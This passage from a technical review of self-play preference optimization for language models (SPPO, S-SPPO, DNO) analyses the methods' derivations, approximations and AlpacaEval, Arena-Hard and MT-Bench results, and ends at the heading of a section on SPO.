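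Coin flips are also a poor model of a judge that can tell good answers from bad. At the other extreme, the responses have a strict order, and win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then $Z = (e^\eta - 1)/\eta$. The next table uses this formula. Its last column sums the probabilities implied by the SPPO targets over all responses, $\sum_y \pi_t(y \mid x)\,e^{\eta(P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - 1/2)}$. For a real policy, this sum would be 1.

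| $\eta$ | Constant in SPPO, $\eta/2$ | $\log Z$ for ordered responses | Sum of target probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0504 | 1.0004 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.541 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.70 | 14.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 95.4 | $5 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 1000 | 500 | 993.1 | $10^{214}$ |

Wu and colleagues acknowledge this in Appendix A, where they work through the ordered case and show that $\log Z$ approaches $\eta$, instead of $\eta/2$, when $\eta$ is around 1000.

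No policy can match targets that sum to $10^{214}$, however large the network or good the data, because a policy's probabilities add up to 1. The theorem's realizability assumption therefore fails for the SPPO loss. The same failure occurs whenever two responses have different win rates, though it is negligible for small $\eta$.

What does a policy converge to if it minimizes a loss with unreachable targets? Write $\delta = \log Z_t(x) - \eta/2$ for the error in the constant. Expanding the square gives

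$$\text{loss with } \tfrac{\eta}{2} \;=\; \text{loss with } \log Z_t \;+\; 2\delta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi) \;+\; \text{a term without } \pi.$$

The wrong constant therefore acts as a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi)$, which is large when the new policy gives very little probability to responses that the old one often generated. The penalty makes the new policy less likely to drop those responses. The identity applies when the average is over all the policy's responses, not just the two selected from each five.

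Rock, paper, scissors shows the size of the effect. For a policy that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with $\eta = 1000$, the exact update moves almost all the probability to paper and leaves rock with about $10^{-54}$. The policy that minimizes the loss with $\eta/2$ plays paper 96% of the time and rock 4%. This second policy is hardly safer, since an opponent who plays scissors beats it 96% of the time and beats the first practically always.

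### Targets of 400 nats

A response that beats the other four samples outright has an estimated win rate of $(4 + 0.5)/5 = 0.9$, so its target log-ratio is $1000 \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 400$ nats. A response that loses to all four has a target of −400 nats. PairRM's probabilities are never exactly 0 or 1, so the targets never quite reach these limits, but they come close when the judge is fairly confident.

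The winning response usually cannot reach its target, because a probability is at most 1 and so the log-ratio cannot exceed $-\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. At the per-token confidence in the earlier example, a 500-token response has a probability of about $e^{-250}$. Even a model that always wrote this response would have a log-ratio of only 250, which is 150 below the target.

The constant causes this. Suppose the five responses have a strict order, with estimated win rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The normalizing constant computed from these values is $\log Z \approx 900 - \log 5 = 898.4$, so the target is $\log 5$, or 1.6 nats, for the winner and −798 for the loser. The exact update on the five samples therefore multiplies the winner's probability by five, which gives it the group's whole share, and reduces the others' probabilities to almost zero. Replacing 898.4 with 500 raises the winner's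 factor from 5 to $e^{400}$.

If training actually took steps of this size, the outcome should depend heavily on the target, and one of SPPO's ablations suggests that it does not. Wu and colleagues still sampled five responses per prompt and kept the same winner and loser, but they estimated the win rates from those two alone ($K = 2$). A clear winner then has an estimated win rate of $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$ and a target of 250 nats. They tested the Mistral model on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares its answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, was 28.53% with $K = 5$ and 28.26% with $K = 2$.

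The gap of 0.27 points is well within sampling error, which is roughly 1.5 points for a win rate near 30% on 805 prompts. It is also small compared with the variation between training runs. Wu and colleagues released another checkpoint of the Mistral model, trained with the same $\eta$ and optimizer, that scores 30.46, although other details of its training may differ. They read the ablation as evidence that SPPO tolerates noisy win-rate estimates. That may be right, but the change from 400 to 250 is mostly a change of scale, which would have affected the result noticeably if $\eta$ were really the step size.

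A likely explanation is that the optimizer determines the actual step size, though this is inferred from the published settings and nobody involved claims it. The gradient of the squared error is proportional to the difference between the log-ratio and its target. The log-ratio is zero at the start of a round, and as long as it stays far below 400, the difference is practically equal to the target. Multiplying all targets by 5/8 therefore multiplies the whole gradient by about 5/8. The model card for *Mistral7B PairRM SPPO Iter3* lists the optimizer as RMSProp, which divides the gradient of each weight by a running average of that gradient's recent size. The common factor of 5/8 cancels in this division, so the learning rate sets the length of the step and the gradient only sets its direction.

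How far the policy moves in a round then depends on when training stops. The same card gives the number of epochs as "18.0 (stop at epoch=1.0)", so the learning rate follows an 18-epoch schedule, but training ends after one epoch. The learning rate warms up from zero over the first tenth of training. If that means a tenth of the scheduled epochs, as is standard, the warm-up lasts 1.8 epochs, and the Mistral model's training stops partway through it, with the learning rate at about $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ rather than the nominal $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

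The model card for UCLA-AGI's *Llama 3 Instruct 8B SPPO Iter3* lists the same $\eta$ and nominal learning rate but a schedule of six epochs, although the paper gives 18 for both models. With six epochs, the warm-up ends after 0.6 epochs, and the average learning rate for Llama works out to about two and a half times that for Mistral. If this inference is correct, the two models took quite different steps with the same $\eta$ of 1000.

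Anyone can check this inference by computing the log-ratios of sampled winners between consecutive checkpoints, since the weights after each round are public. Values near 400, or near the ceiling set by the response's own probability, would refute it, while values of a few nats or a few tens of nats would confirm that $\eta$ had stopped working as a step size.

With a smaller $\eta$, such as $\eta = 1$, the targets would lie between −0.4 and 0.4 nats. The model could reach them within the round, and the squared error would stop it from going further. The win rates would then set the size of the change, as in the theorem. But progress would be slow, because a clear winner would become only about 1.5 times as likely in a round, and three rounds would not change the model much.

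### The policy-gradient reading

Wu and colleagues answer the objection about the constant by saying that it serves only as a baseline and does not need to be accurate. They base this on a second interpretation of their loss, as a form of *policy gradient*, the standard reinforcement learning technique for raising the probability of actions in proportion to their reward.

Let the reward of a response be its win rate against $\pi_t$, and subtract the usual penalty for moving away from $\pi_t$, with weight $\beta = 1/\eta$:

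$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right].$$

This is the objective that the exponential-weights update maximizes exactly. Its gradient with respect to the weights of the model is

$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - b(x)\right)\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

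The *baseline* $b(x)$ can be any number that depends only on the prompt. It doesn't change the average of the gradient estimate, because probabilities always add up to one and therefore $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)] = 0$. A good baseline reduces the noise in the estimate.

At the start of a round, when $\pi = \pi_t$, the gradient of the squared error equals $-2\eta\,\nabla J$, with $1/2$ as the baseline $b(x)$. The first gradient step of SPPO therefore goes in exactly the policy-gradient direction, whatever constant replaces $\log Z$. Wu and colleagues describe $\frac{1}{\eta}\log Z_t(x)$ as the best possible baseline and $1/2$ as a workable approximation to it. Tang and colleagues instead say that the average win rate of the policy's own responses is the baseline that reduces noise the most, and they fix it at $1/2$ because an estimate from a small batch would add noise.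 Self-play keeps that average at exactly $1/2$, so the choice looks better on Tang and colleagues' account than on Wu and colleagues'.

The argument is sound for the first step of a round with an unselected sample, but it weakens after that. SPPO draws its responses at the start of the round, then takes about 310 steps on them while the policy moves away from $\pi_t$. The baseline cancels only if the responses come from the policy currently being trained, which is why Tang and colleagues need an on-policy assumption to equate the squared error with policy gradient. Without that assumption, an error in the constant leaves the KL penalty from the expanded square, with weight $2\delta$.

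Keeping only the best and worst of five responses causes a bigger problem, because the baseline then does not cancel even at the first step. An average over these two is not an average over the policy's responses, so a shift in the constant raises or lowers both together. In the example with ordered responses, $\log Z$ for the whole population is 993. The targets would then be −93 for the winner and −893 for the loser, and training would push the best response down along with the worst. With 500, the winner goes up. The constant therefore determines whether the winner goes up or down, which a baseline should not do. The inaccurate value gives the more useful direction, and this may be one reason why SPPO works.

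Only part of the equilibrium argument holds under this reading. The reward is still a win rate against the current policy, so the method needs no Bradley-Terry score and can respond to cyclic preferences. A Nash equilibrium in which every response has a win rate of 1/2 is still a fixed point, since all the targets are zero there and $\log Z$ is exactly $\eta/2$. But some bad policies are also fixed points. A policy that always writes the same response only ties with itself, so its target is zero even if every alternative would beat it.

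The regret bound no longer holds, because it requires the exact update in every round. A small enough policy-gradient step guarantees only an improvement in $J$, which means the new policy does better against the previous one. Each policy can improve on the last in this way while the sequence still cycles.

This reading also shows that the penalty constrains the policy only weakly. With $\eta = 1000$, the penalty weight is 0.001, so a response that has become $e^{10}$ times more likely incurs a penalty of only 0.01, equivalent to one percentage point of win rate. The penalty is also measured from the latest policy, so nothing in the loss keeps the third model close to the original. Tang and colleagues argue that this encourages over-optimization, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's errors, especially when the judge is as small as PairRM and the responses are unlike those of the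 starting model. They added a penalty for distance from the original model to the SPPO loss. With tuned penalties, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.5% to 35.4% for Mistral and from 38.77% to 43.66% for Llama. These gains are much larger than the difference between $K = 5$ and $K = 2$, which suggests that the lack of such a penalty hurts SPPO more than the rough win-rate estimates do.

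### Near-identical responses and confident verdicts

SPPO treats the estimated win rate as a quantity to match, so it matters whether a response with an estimate of 0.9 would actually win 90% of the time. *S-SPPO* argues that it often would not. Xiwen Chen and colleagues compared the *margin* of a response, $|\hat P - 1/2|$, with the similarity in meaning between the winner and the loser. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which maps texts with similar meanings to vectors with similar directions. If two responses say nearly the same thing, a calibrated judge should give a win rate close to 1/2. PairRM often gave large margins even to pairs with a similarity above 0.9, and this held for three different embedding models.

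Chen and colleagues worry that training then forces the model to separate two answers that hardly differ, so that it fits the judge's noise. Selection makes this worse, though they do not say so, because SPPO trains on the highest-scoring response as a winner even when all five responses are near-copies.

The main remedy is to shrink the margin. If $S$ is the similarity between winner and loser, from 0 to 1, the corrected win rate is

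$$\hat P_c = \frac{1}{2} + (1 - S)\left(\hat P - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

For a pair with $S = 0.9$, an estimate of 0.9 becomes 0.54, and the target falls from 400 nats to 40. The correction never reverses which answer is favored, so when the embedding model misses a small but decisive difference, such as a minus sign in a calculation, the pair contributes less to training but doesn't push it in the wrong direction. However, the correction does change the game, and an equilibrium of the corrected game need not be an equilibrium of the original one. For example, if one answer is right and another is identical except for that minus sign, people would always prefer the first, but the corrected game counts the two as nearly tied.

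The correction fits the inference about the optimizer. RMSProp removes a factor that all pairs share but preserves their relative weights. Shrinking the targets of near-identical pairs reduces their share of the gradient, so S-SPPO in effect reweights the training data. This can help even if the model never gets close to its targets.

A second component adds the term $\lambda\, h(y_w)^\top h(y_l)$ to the loss, where $h$ is the model's internal representation of a response, scaled to length one. Minimizing this term pushes the representations of winner and loser apart. The experiments set $\lambda = 1$, so the term lies between −1 and 1, whereas the squared error for a target of 40 starts at 1,600. As printed, the second component should therefore have very little influence on the gradient. Chen and colleagues prove that the term shifts the equilibrium by an edge of at most $2\lambda M$, where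 $M$ is the largest size of the term. With $\lambda = 1$ and $M = 1$ the bound is 2, which is uninformative because no edge can exceed 1/2.

The experiments follow the SPPO set-up, with the same models, prompts, judge and $\eta$. The table gives win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds. Both evaluators compare the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Model and evaluator | SPPO, length-controlled | S-SPPO, length-controlled | SPPO, raw | S-SPPO, raw |
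|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GPT-4 | 28.53 | 30.84 | 31.02 | 35.09 |
| Llama, GPT-4 | 38.77 | 40.95 | 39.85 | 46.52 |
| Mistral, GPT-4 Turbo | 34.90 | 36.13 | 39.46 | 40.26 |
| Llama, GPT-4 Turbo | 44.79 | 47.46 | 46.84 | 52.19 |

The abstract of *S-SPPO* leads with 52.19% and 47.46%, both from the evaluator that gives higher scores. Comparing these numbers with the 38.77% in the SPPO paper would exaggerate the progress, since the released SPPO model also scores six points higher with GPT-4 Turbo as evaluator. When both models are scored by the same evaluator, the length-controlled gain is between 1.2 and 2.7 points. The raw gains are larger in three of the four rows, but S-SPPO's answers are also longer. With GPT-4 as evaluator, Llama's average answer grew from 2,066 to 2,287 characters.

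A gain of two points is not much more than the sampling error of a single score, but S-SPPO also scores higher on the other benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended questions, the final Llama model scores 31.5 against 29.8 for SPPO, and on MT-Bench, which grades two-turn conversations out of 10, it scores 8.22 against 7.93. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where embedding models might have hurt performance, the two methods score about the same, at 78.9% and 78.2%. Chen and colleagues call SPPO's decline on Arena-Hard over the three rounds a "severe performance collapse", though the score fell only from 31.0 to 29.8.

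In the ablation on Llama, with GPT-4 Turbo as evaluator, the shrunken margins account for more of the improvement than the repulsion term. The length-controlled win rate rises from 44.79% to 46.16% with the shrunken margins alone, to 45.20% with the repulsion term alone, and to 47.46% with both. The 0.41-point gain from repulsion alone is too small to distinguish from noise, as expected from the size of the term. The further 1.3 points that it seems to add when combined with the shrunken margins are harder to explain, and repeated training runs would show whether they are real.

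## Direct Nash Optimization: from win-rate differences to a loss on rated pairs

SPPO fits one log-ratio at a time, so it needs a value for $\log Z_t(x)$, which it approximates with a constant. DNO fits the difference between the log-ratios of two responses to the same prompt. Both log-ratios contain the same $\log Z_t(x)$, so it cancels.

### Cancelling the normalizing constant

Multiply the log-ratio equation by $\beta = 1/\eta$, write it once for $y_1$ and once for $y_2$, and subtract:

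$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)} = P(y_1 \succ \pi_t \mid x) - P(y_2 \succ \pi_t \mid x).$$

The subtraction loses no information. A policy that satisfies this equation for every pair has the right log-ratios up to a shift shared by all responses to the prompt, and only one shift makes the probabilities add up to one. (In the formula that Rosset and colleagues print before subtracting, the logarithm in front of $Z_t$ is missing. The slip is harmless because the term cancels.)

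For training, let $d_\pi$ be the left side with the trained policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi_{t+1}$, and let $d$ be the right side, the *win-rate gap*. Rosset and colleagues put both through the sigmoid and compare them by cross-entropy:

$$\ell_{\text{DNO}} = -\sigma(d)\log\sigma(d_\pi) - \sigma(-d)\log\sigma(-d_\pi).$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to $d_\pi$ is $\sigma(d_\pi) - \sigma(d)$. Training therefore raises $d_\pi$ when it is below $d$, lowers it when it is above, and stops when the two are equal.

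$\sigma(d)$ depends on how $y_1$ and $y_2$ each do against the current policy, so it is not the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, which is what the sigmoid gives in the Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier example, the policy plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each. Scissors always beats paper, but paper has a win rate of 0.625 against this policy and scissors only 0.375. The target for paper over scissors is therefore $\sigma(0.25) = 0.56$, and training favours paper, whereas a loss based on the direct comparison would favour scissors.

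Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, aims at the same target as DNO's regression by minimizing the KL divergence of the trained policy from that target. This divergence is an average over the trained policy's own responses, so PPO needs fresh samples as the policy changes, and in practice also a baseline to reduce noise. DNO's regression has the advantage that its solution is the same whichever policies supply the pairs, as long as the pairs cover the relevant responses. Rosset and colleagues can therefore sample one large batch at the start of each round and add responses from other models.

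The theoretical algorithm starts from the uniform policy over all responses, computes exact win rates in every round, minimizes the loss, and returns the uniform mixture of the iterates. For a language model, the uniform policy generates random tokens, so the practical version starts from a fine-tuned model.

### The error of one round

Theorem 1 of Rosset and colleagues bounds the distance between the learned policy $\pi_{t+1}$ and the exact target of that round, written here as $\tilde\pi_{t+1}$. They measure it by *total variation* (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. The bound, for $N$ training pairs, is

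$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_{t+1}, \tilde\pi_{t+1}\big)^2\Big] \le O\!\left(\frac{C_t\, R_{\max}^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\right),$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the model class and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The theorem requires realizability and a limit $R_{\max}$ on the size of every log-ratio, for every policy in the class and every response.

The *concentrability coefficient* $C_t$ measures coverage. Let $g(y) = \log\big(\tilde\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)/\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)\big)$ be the error of the learned policy on a response, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the policies that supply the training pairs. Then

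$$C_t = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \tilde\pi_{t+1},\, y_2 \sim \pi_{t+1}}\big[(g(y_1) - g(y_2))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \mu_1,\, y_2 \sim \mu_2}\big[(g(y_1) - g(y_2))^2\big]}.$$

The coefficient is large if the errors are small on the training pairs but large on the responses that the target and the learned policy generate.

The proof starts from a small training loss, which means that $\sigma(d_\pi)$ is close to $\sigma(d)$ on the training pairs. Win-rate gaps lie between −1 and 1, where the sigmoid is steep, so $d_\pi$ must also be close to $d$. The coefficient $C_t$ extends this result to responses from the target and the learned policy, which implies that the total variation between the two policies is small.

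Rosset and colleagues use the theorem to argue for sampling the pairs from the current policy. This works well when the step size $\eta$ is small. The exact update implies that $C_t$ is at most about $e^{\eta}$ if the learned policy is close to the target, and this bound is 1.1 for $\eta = 0.1$. But the paper's experiments use a DPO coefficient of 0.1 or 0.05. If that coefficient is $\beta$, then $\eta = 1/\beta$ is 10 or 20, and the bound is already about 22,000 for $\eta = 10$.

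The bound gives no numerical guarantee for a large network. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has $\log|\Pi|$ of about $7.8 \times 10^{10}$, and the first round of training used about 61,000 pairs. Even with $C_t$ and $R_{\max}$ set to 1, the fraction is about 1.3 million, but total variation never exceeds 1. Counting every possible setting of the weights is a crude way to measure the size of a model class, and nobody expects such bounds to be tight for neural networks. The theorem is more useful as a guide to which quantities matter.

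Even a small total variation in each round would not be enough for the regret proof. Mistakes on very unlikely responses barely affect total variation or SPPO's squared error, but the proof must also hold for comparators that always choose one of those responses.

### REBEL and the cost of fitting differences

REBEL, a method that Gao and colleagues published in the same year, fits the same difference by squared error when the reward is a win rate, according to Wu and colleagues. In the notation above, it then minimizes $(d_\pi - d)^2$.

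With exact win rates, both losses have the same solution. They also have nearly the same shape near that solution, because the cross-entropy exceeds its minimum by roughly an eighth of the squared error for gaps between −1 and 1.

When the estimated gap is noisy, squared error and cross-entropy give slightly different fits. Suppose the true gap is 0.5, but the estimate is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The best fit by squared error is 0.5. The best fit by cross-entropy is 0.47, which is slightly too low, because the average of $\sigma(0)$ and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.616, and this corresponds to a gap of 0.47. This bias is small enough that DNO's loss could also have worked with estimated win rates.

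Wu and colleagues object to both methods for the same reason they object to DPO. They cite a result by Pal and colleagues that a pairwise loss may widen the gap between the probabilities of two responses without making the preferred one more likely, so both may become less likely.

The objection is sound, although a fall in both probabilities is not in itself an error. With a large $\eta$, the exact update also lowers the probabilities of both responses in most pairs, because it moves nearly all the probability to the few best responses. With a pairwise loss on a handful of samples, however, the lost probability can go to any other responses, including worse ones.

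### The practical algorithm

In the experiments, Rosset and colleagues replace the exact win rates with ratings and their derived loss with the DPO loss. They start from Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, and split the UltraFeedback prompts into three separate parts, one per round. A round goes as follows:

1. The current policy (the *student*) writes five responses to each prompt. GPT-4 Turbo (the *teacher*) has already written a sixth, which they call the "gold" response.
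2. GPT-4 Turbo reads all six side by side and rates each on a scale of six points, using a rubric that rewards relevance, correctness and concision.
3. Responses rated 5 or 6 can serve as winners. A loser must score at least two points lower than the winner, or one point lower if the student wrote the winner.
4. Training also reuses some earlier pairs, up to 30% of those from the previous round, 15% from the round before, and so on. Nobody samples or rates these again.
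5. The model trains for at most one pass on the pairs with the DPO loss, with the current policy as the reference.

Rating six answers in one query is cheaper than comparing every pair separately, which would require the judge to process each answer five times instead of once. Rating is still the most expensive step. In the largest run, each round used about 100,000 prompts and cost about \$34,000 for rating and \$6,000 for sampling.

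The minimum score of 5 departs from the preference game, and the derivation does not cover this difference. In the game, a response only has to beat its opponents, and every prompt counts. With the minimum, a prompt gives no training signal if no candidate scores at least 5, even if one answer is clearly better than the rest.

### Why close pairs are a problem for the DPO loss

The DPO loss is the DNO loss with the target $\sigma(d)$ replaced by 1. This is a large change, because the win-rate difference $d$ is at most 1. Even if one response always wins and the other always loses, the DNO target is only $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$.

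If two responses have win rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the gap is 0.8, the target is 0.69, and the exact update separates the log-ratios by 8 nats. At that separation, the DNO loss has zero gradient. The DPO loss still pushes the responses apart with a weight of $1 - 0.69 = 0.31$, down from 0.5 at the start, and it has no finite minimum. For win rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the DNO loss starts with a weight of 0.05, while the DPO loss still starts with 0.5. The DPO loss therefore gives near-ties and clear wins the same initial weight. Discarding the near-ties removes the worst of these errors.

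Rosset and colleagues justify the replacement by rescaling. Multiplying all the win rates and $\beta$ by the same constant $c$ also multiplies $d$ and $d_\pi$ by $c$, so they still agree at the same policy and the exact update does not change. But the target becomes $\sigma(cd)$, which approaches 1 as $c$ grows. The coefficient in the DPO loss then stands for $c\beta$ instead of $\beta$, and Rosset and colleagues expect the appropriate value to be larger.

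The change of scale makes the exact solution harder to learn, because a large $c$ moves the targets into the flat part of the sigmoid, where a small error in the predicted probability can correspond to a large error in the win-rate gap. Rosset and colleagues state that a larger coefficient worsens the sample complexity but do not quantify the effect. Including the factor $c$ in the relevant step of their proof multiplies the required number of pairs by $\big((1 - \sigma(1))/(1 - \sigma(c))\big)^2$. The next table uses this formula for a target of 0.95.

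| Win-rate gap of the pair | Scale $c$ needed | Increase in required pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.9 | 29 times |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 120 times |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 9,500 times |
| 0.2 | 14.7 | $4 \times 10^{11}$ times |

These are worst-case figures from an upper bound, so they do not predict how much data training needs in practice. They still explain the large-margin rule, because a modest $c$ is enough when the gaps are wide.

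The rescaling also changes which update the training approximates. With a DPO coefficient of 0.1 and $c = 3.7$, $\beta$ is 0.027 and the step size $\eta$ is 37. The regret bound is uninformative for any $\eta$ of 4 or more, so approximating the target better moves DNO further from the step sizes where the bound is informative.

Some direct evidence supports the filter. Rosset and colleagues ran ordinary DPO for one pass on the original UltraFeedback pairs. The model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.60% when trained on all 63,000 pairs and 11.60% when trained on only the 42,000 whose ratings differed by at least one point out of ten. The difference is small and comes from one run of each kind.

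### Ratings instead of win rates

Each response's rating is a single number, so the ratings rank the candidates for a prompt and, like Bradley-Terry scores, cannot express a cycle. If the judge's preferences form a cycle, the pairs built from the ratings will either contradict one of those preferences or leave the responses tied.

The exact update also uses a single number for each response in each round, its win rate, so ranking responses by a single number is not itself a problem. Unlike rubric scores, however, win rates depend on the current policy. When a policy shifts from rock towards scissors, paper's win rate falls and rock's rises. The rubric covers whether an answer is correct and concise, and neither property depends on what the policy usually writes. With a fixed score for each response, the game reduces to maximizing that score, which doesn't require finding a Nash equilibrium.

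Rosset and colleagues call GPT-4 a "best-effort general preference model" because they show it all the candidates together. If the ratings are partly relative, an answer's score may fall when the other candidates improve, so the scores would again depend somewhat on the policy. The average score of the teacher's responses fell from 4.99 to 4.59 over three rounds, which hints at this effect. But the prompts also changed between rounds, and Rosset and colleagues don't know whether the decline is harmless.

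The teacher's responses are a second departure from self-play. Rosset and colleagues report the following numbers of new training pairs:

| Round | Teacher beats student | Student beats teacher | Student beats student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,700 | 4,200 | 25,900 |
| 2 | 20,300 | 19,400 | 62,900 |
| 3 | 7,100 | 32,400 | 10,900 |

In the third round, only 22% of the pairs compare two of the policy's own responses. The regression allows pairs from any source, but the theorem's win rates are against the current policy alone. In practice, each of the policy's responses competes with four others from the policy and one from the teacher, GPT-4 Turbo. Beating the teacher is a reasonable goal for a small model, but it is different from the goal of the preference game, which is a policy that no other policy beats on average.

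Reusing pairs from earlier rounds causes a similar mismatch. The exact loss uses their win rates against the latest policy, but the stored ratings come from an earlier comparison. Rosset and colleagues reuse old pairs to keep the model from returning to earlier bad behavior. This is sensible if the ratings measure fixed quality, but the more they depend on the current policy, the sooner they go out of date.

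### Is practical DNO just iterative DPO?

According to Wu and colleagues, the practical version of DNO follows the iterative-DPO framework and uses the DPO loss, not the one the DNO paper derives. They also point out that it relies on GPT-4 for gold responses and numerical scores, while SPPO requires only the small PairRM model. They were presenting a competing method, but their description of the algorithm is accurate.

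Rosset and colleagues say the resemblance is by design. They wanted the simplicity of DPO, and they argue that sampling, ranking and filtering pairs brings the practical algorithm close to the theoretical one. The broader framework allows other ways of sampling and a version for regularized preferences. They also say that the KL term in DNO comes from no-regret learning, whereas in DPO and PPO it is meant to keep each policy improvement reliable. From this they conclude that "a meticulously designed iterative DPO algorithm" could approach the Nash equilibrium of any preference function.

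That conclusion goes beyond the paper's evidence. Theorem 1 covers the cross-entropy loss with exact win rates, and no result in the paper covers the DPO loss on filtered ratings. None of the experiments measures the duality gap or trains with the derived loss, so they cannot show how much worse the replacement performs.

Their experiments do support fresh sampling. They shuffled together the pairs from all three rounds and trained the original model on them in a single pass. The resulting model had a length-controlled win rate of 18.58%, against 22.59% for DNO trained round by round. It scored higher on MT-Bench, 7.70 against 7.48, though that benchmark has only 80 questions. An iterative DPO method would also benefit from fresh samples, so the result does not distinguish between the two descriptions.

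### An independent re-implementation

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt practical DNO from its published description and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. They know of no earlier independent re-implementation. They used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 Turbo as teacher and rater. They set the DPO coefficient to 0.1 and trained only small low-rank matrices added to the weights (LoRA). Realizability is harder to assume with LoRA than when all weights can change. They applied the relaxed one-point margin only when a student response beat the teacher's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly.

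After three rounds, Llama's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, so the results cannot be compared with public leaderboard scores. When a larger open model from the same family did the rating, 62% of Llama's gain and 82% of Mistral's remained. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the gold responses in those runs, so they claim only that the rating step does not require a proprietary model.

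Their ablations on Llama overlap with those of Rosset and colleagues. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates (%) against GPT-4 Turbo in the original study and GPT-4o in the re-implementation.

| Variant | Rosset and colleagues, length-controlled | Rosset and colleagues, raw | Tsai and colleagues, length-controlled | Tsai and colleagues, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 22.59 | 24.97 | 43.90 | 41.77 |
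| Only pairs that the teacher wins | 21.61 | 19.21 | 37.98 | 38.62 |
| Teacher always marked as winner | 16.18 | 16.13 | 35.17 | 41.99 |
| No gold responses | – | – | 36.97 | 40.91 |
| No reuse of earlier pairs | – | – | 35.00 | 41.61 |

In both studies, the full procedure scores highest on the length-controlled measure, but the results differ on how much it helps to let the student learn from pairs in which it beats the teacher. Rosset and colleagues call this imperative, yet it adds only one point on that measure in their own experiment. Tsai and colleagues find a six-point gain on the same measure, but their raw win rates barely change when they remove the gold responses or always mark the teacher as the winner. The full run in their ablation produced much longer answers than the other variants, averaging 5,324 characters against 2,489 to 4,802, so its advantage depends on a length correction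 that nobody has validated for such long answers.

The run without earlier pairs also started from a different model, which had first gone through supervised fine-tuning. A matched run with earlier pairs scored 44.92% length-controlled and 45.14% raw, so removing the earlier pairs lowered the scores by 9.9 and 3.5 points.

The number of student responses sampled per prompt made little difference. The length-controlled win rate was 44.90% with one response, 45.96% with three, 43.90% with five and 44.15% with seven. With one student response and one gold response, every comparison is between student and teacher. That run used 6,733 pairs instead of 68,524 and scored a point higher than the run with five samples. If repeated runs confirmed this result, the comparisons among the student's own responses, which are the self-play part of the method, would contribute little to the benchmark score.

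The margin had no clear effect either. Raising it from one to five points cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but all five length-controlled scores were between 36.60% and 38.99%, with the best at a margin of three. If the large-margin approximation were the main source of error, scores should have improved as the margin grew. However, larger margins also left less data, and a wide gap on the rubric need not mean a wide gap in win rate. Tsai and colleagues add that the margin only selects pairs. Its size does not enter the DPO loss, which gives every selected pair the same weight at the start of a round.

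Differences between implementations were as large as the effects the ablations were meant to measure. In the margin experiment, the run with the standard margin of two scored 37.72%, compared with 43.90% for nominally the same procedure in the other ablations and 45.32% in the main run. The margin experiment used separate scripts and a cap on training steps, so Tsai and colleagues compare its runs only with each other. But a gap of six points between two versions of one algorithm makes it hard to trust a drop of six to nine points from removing a component. The choice between two learning rates also shifted win rates against an older GPT-4 by 5 to 10 points.

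Tsai and colleagues list three sources of approximation error:

- **The large-margin step.** The target is at most 0.73 without rescaling, and rubric scores are not calibrated win rates. They did not vary the DPO coefficient at a fixed margin, which would have tested the rescaling argument.
- **Noisy ratings.** GPT-4o sometimes returned too few scores or mixed up the numbering, and they discarded those prompts. The gold response always came last in the query, so any bias towards a position affected it systematically.
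- **Few samples, drawn once.** Five responses cover little of what a policy can write, and they come from the policy at the start of the round, which training then leaves behind.

They also acknowledge the study's limits. They trained each configuration once, in 2024, so the variation between runs is unknown. GPT-4o wrote the gold responses, rated the candidates, judged the benchmark and served as one of the two opponents. They cite measurements by Li and colleagues showing that a judge favours models trained on its own output, so part of the gain may come from learning to write like GPT-4o. Their SPPO and online DPO baselines ended below the starting model after little tuning, and they draw no conclusions from these results.

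Tsai and colleagues also did not test the game-theoretic claims. They did not check whether DNO works with intransitive preferences, and they evaluated only single checkpoints, not the uniform mixture that the guarantee applies to.

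## SPO: win rates against recent samples as rewards for reinforcement learning

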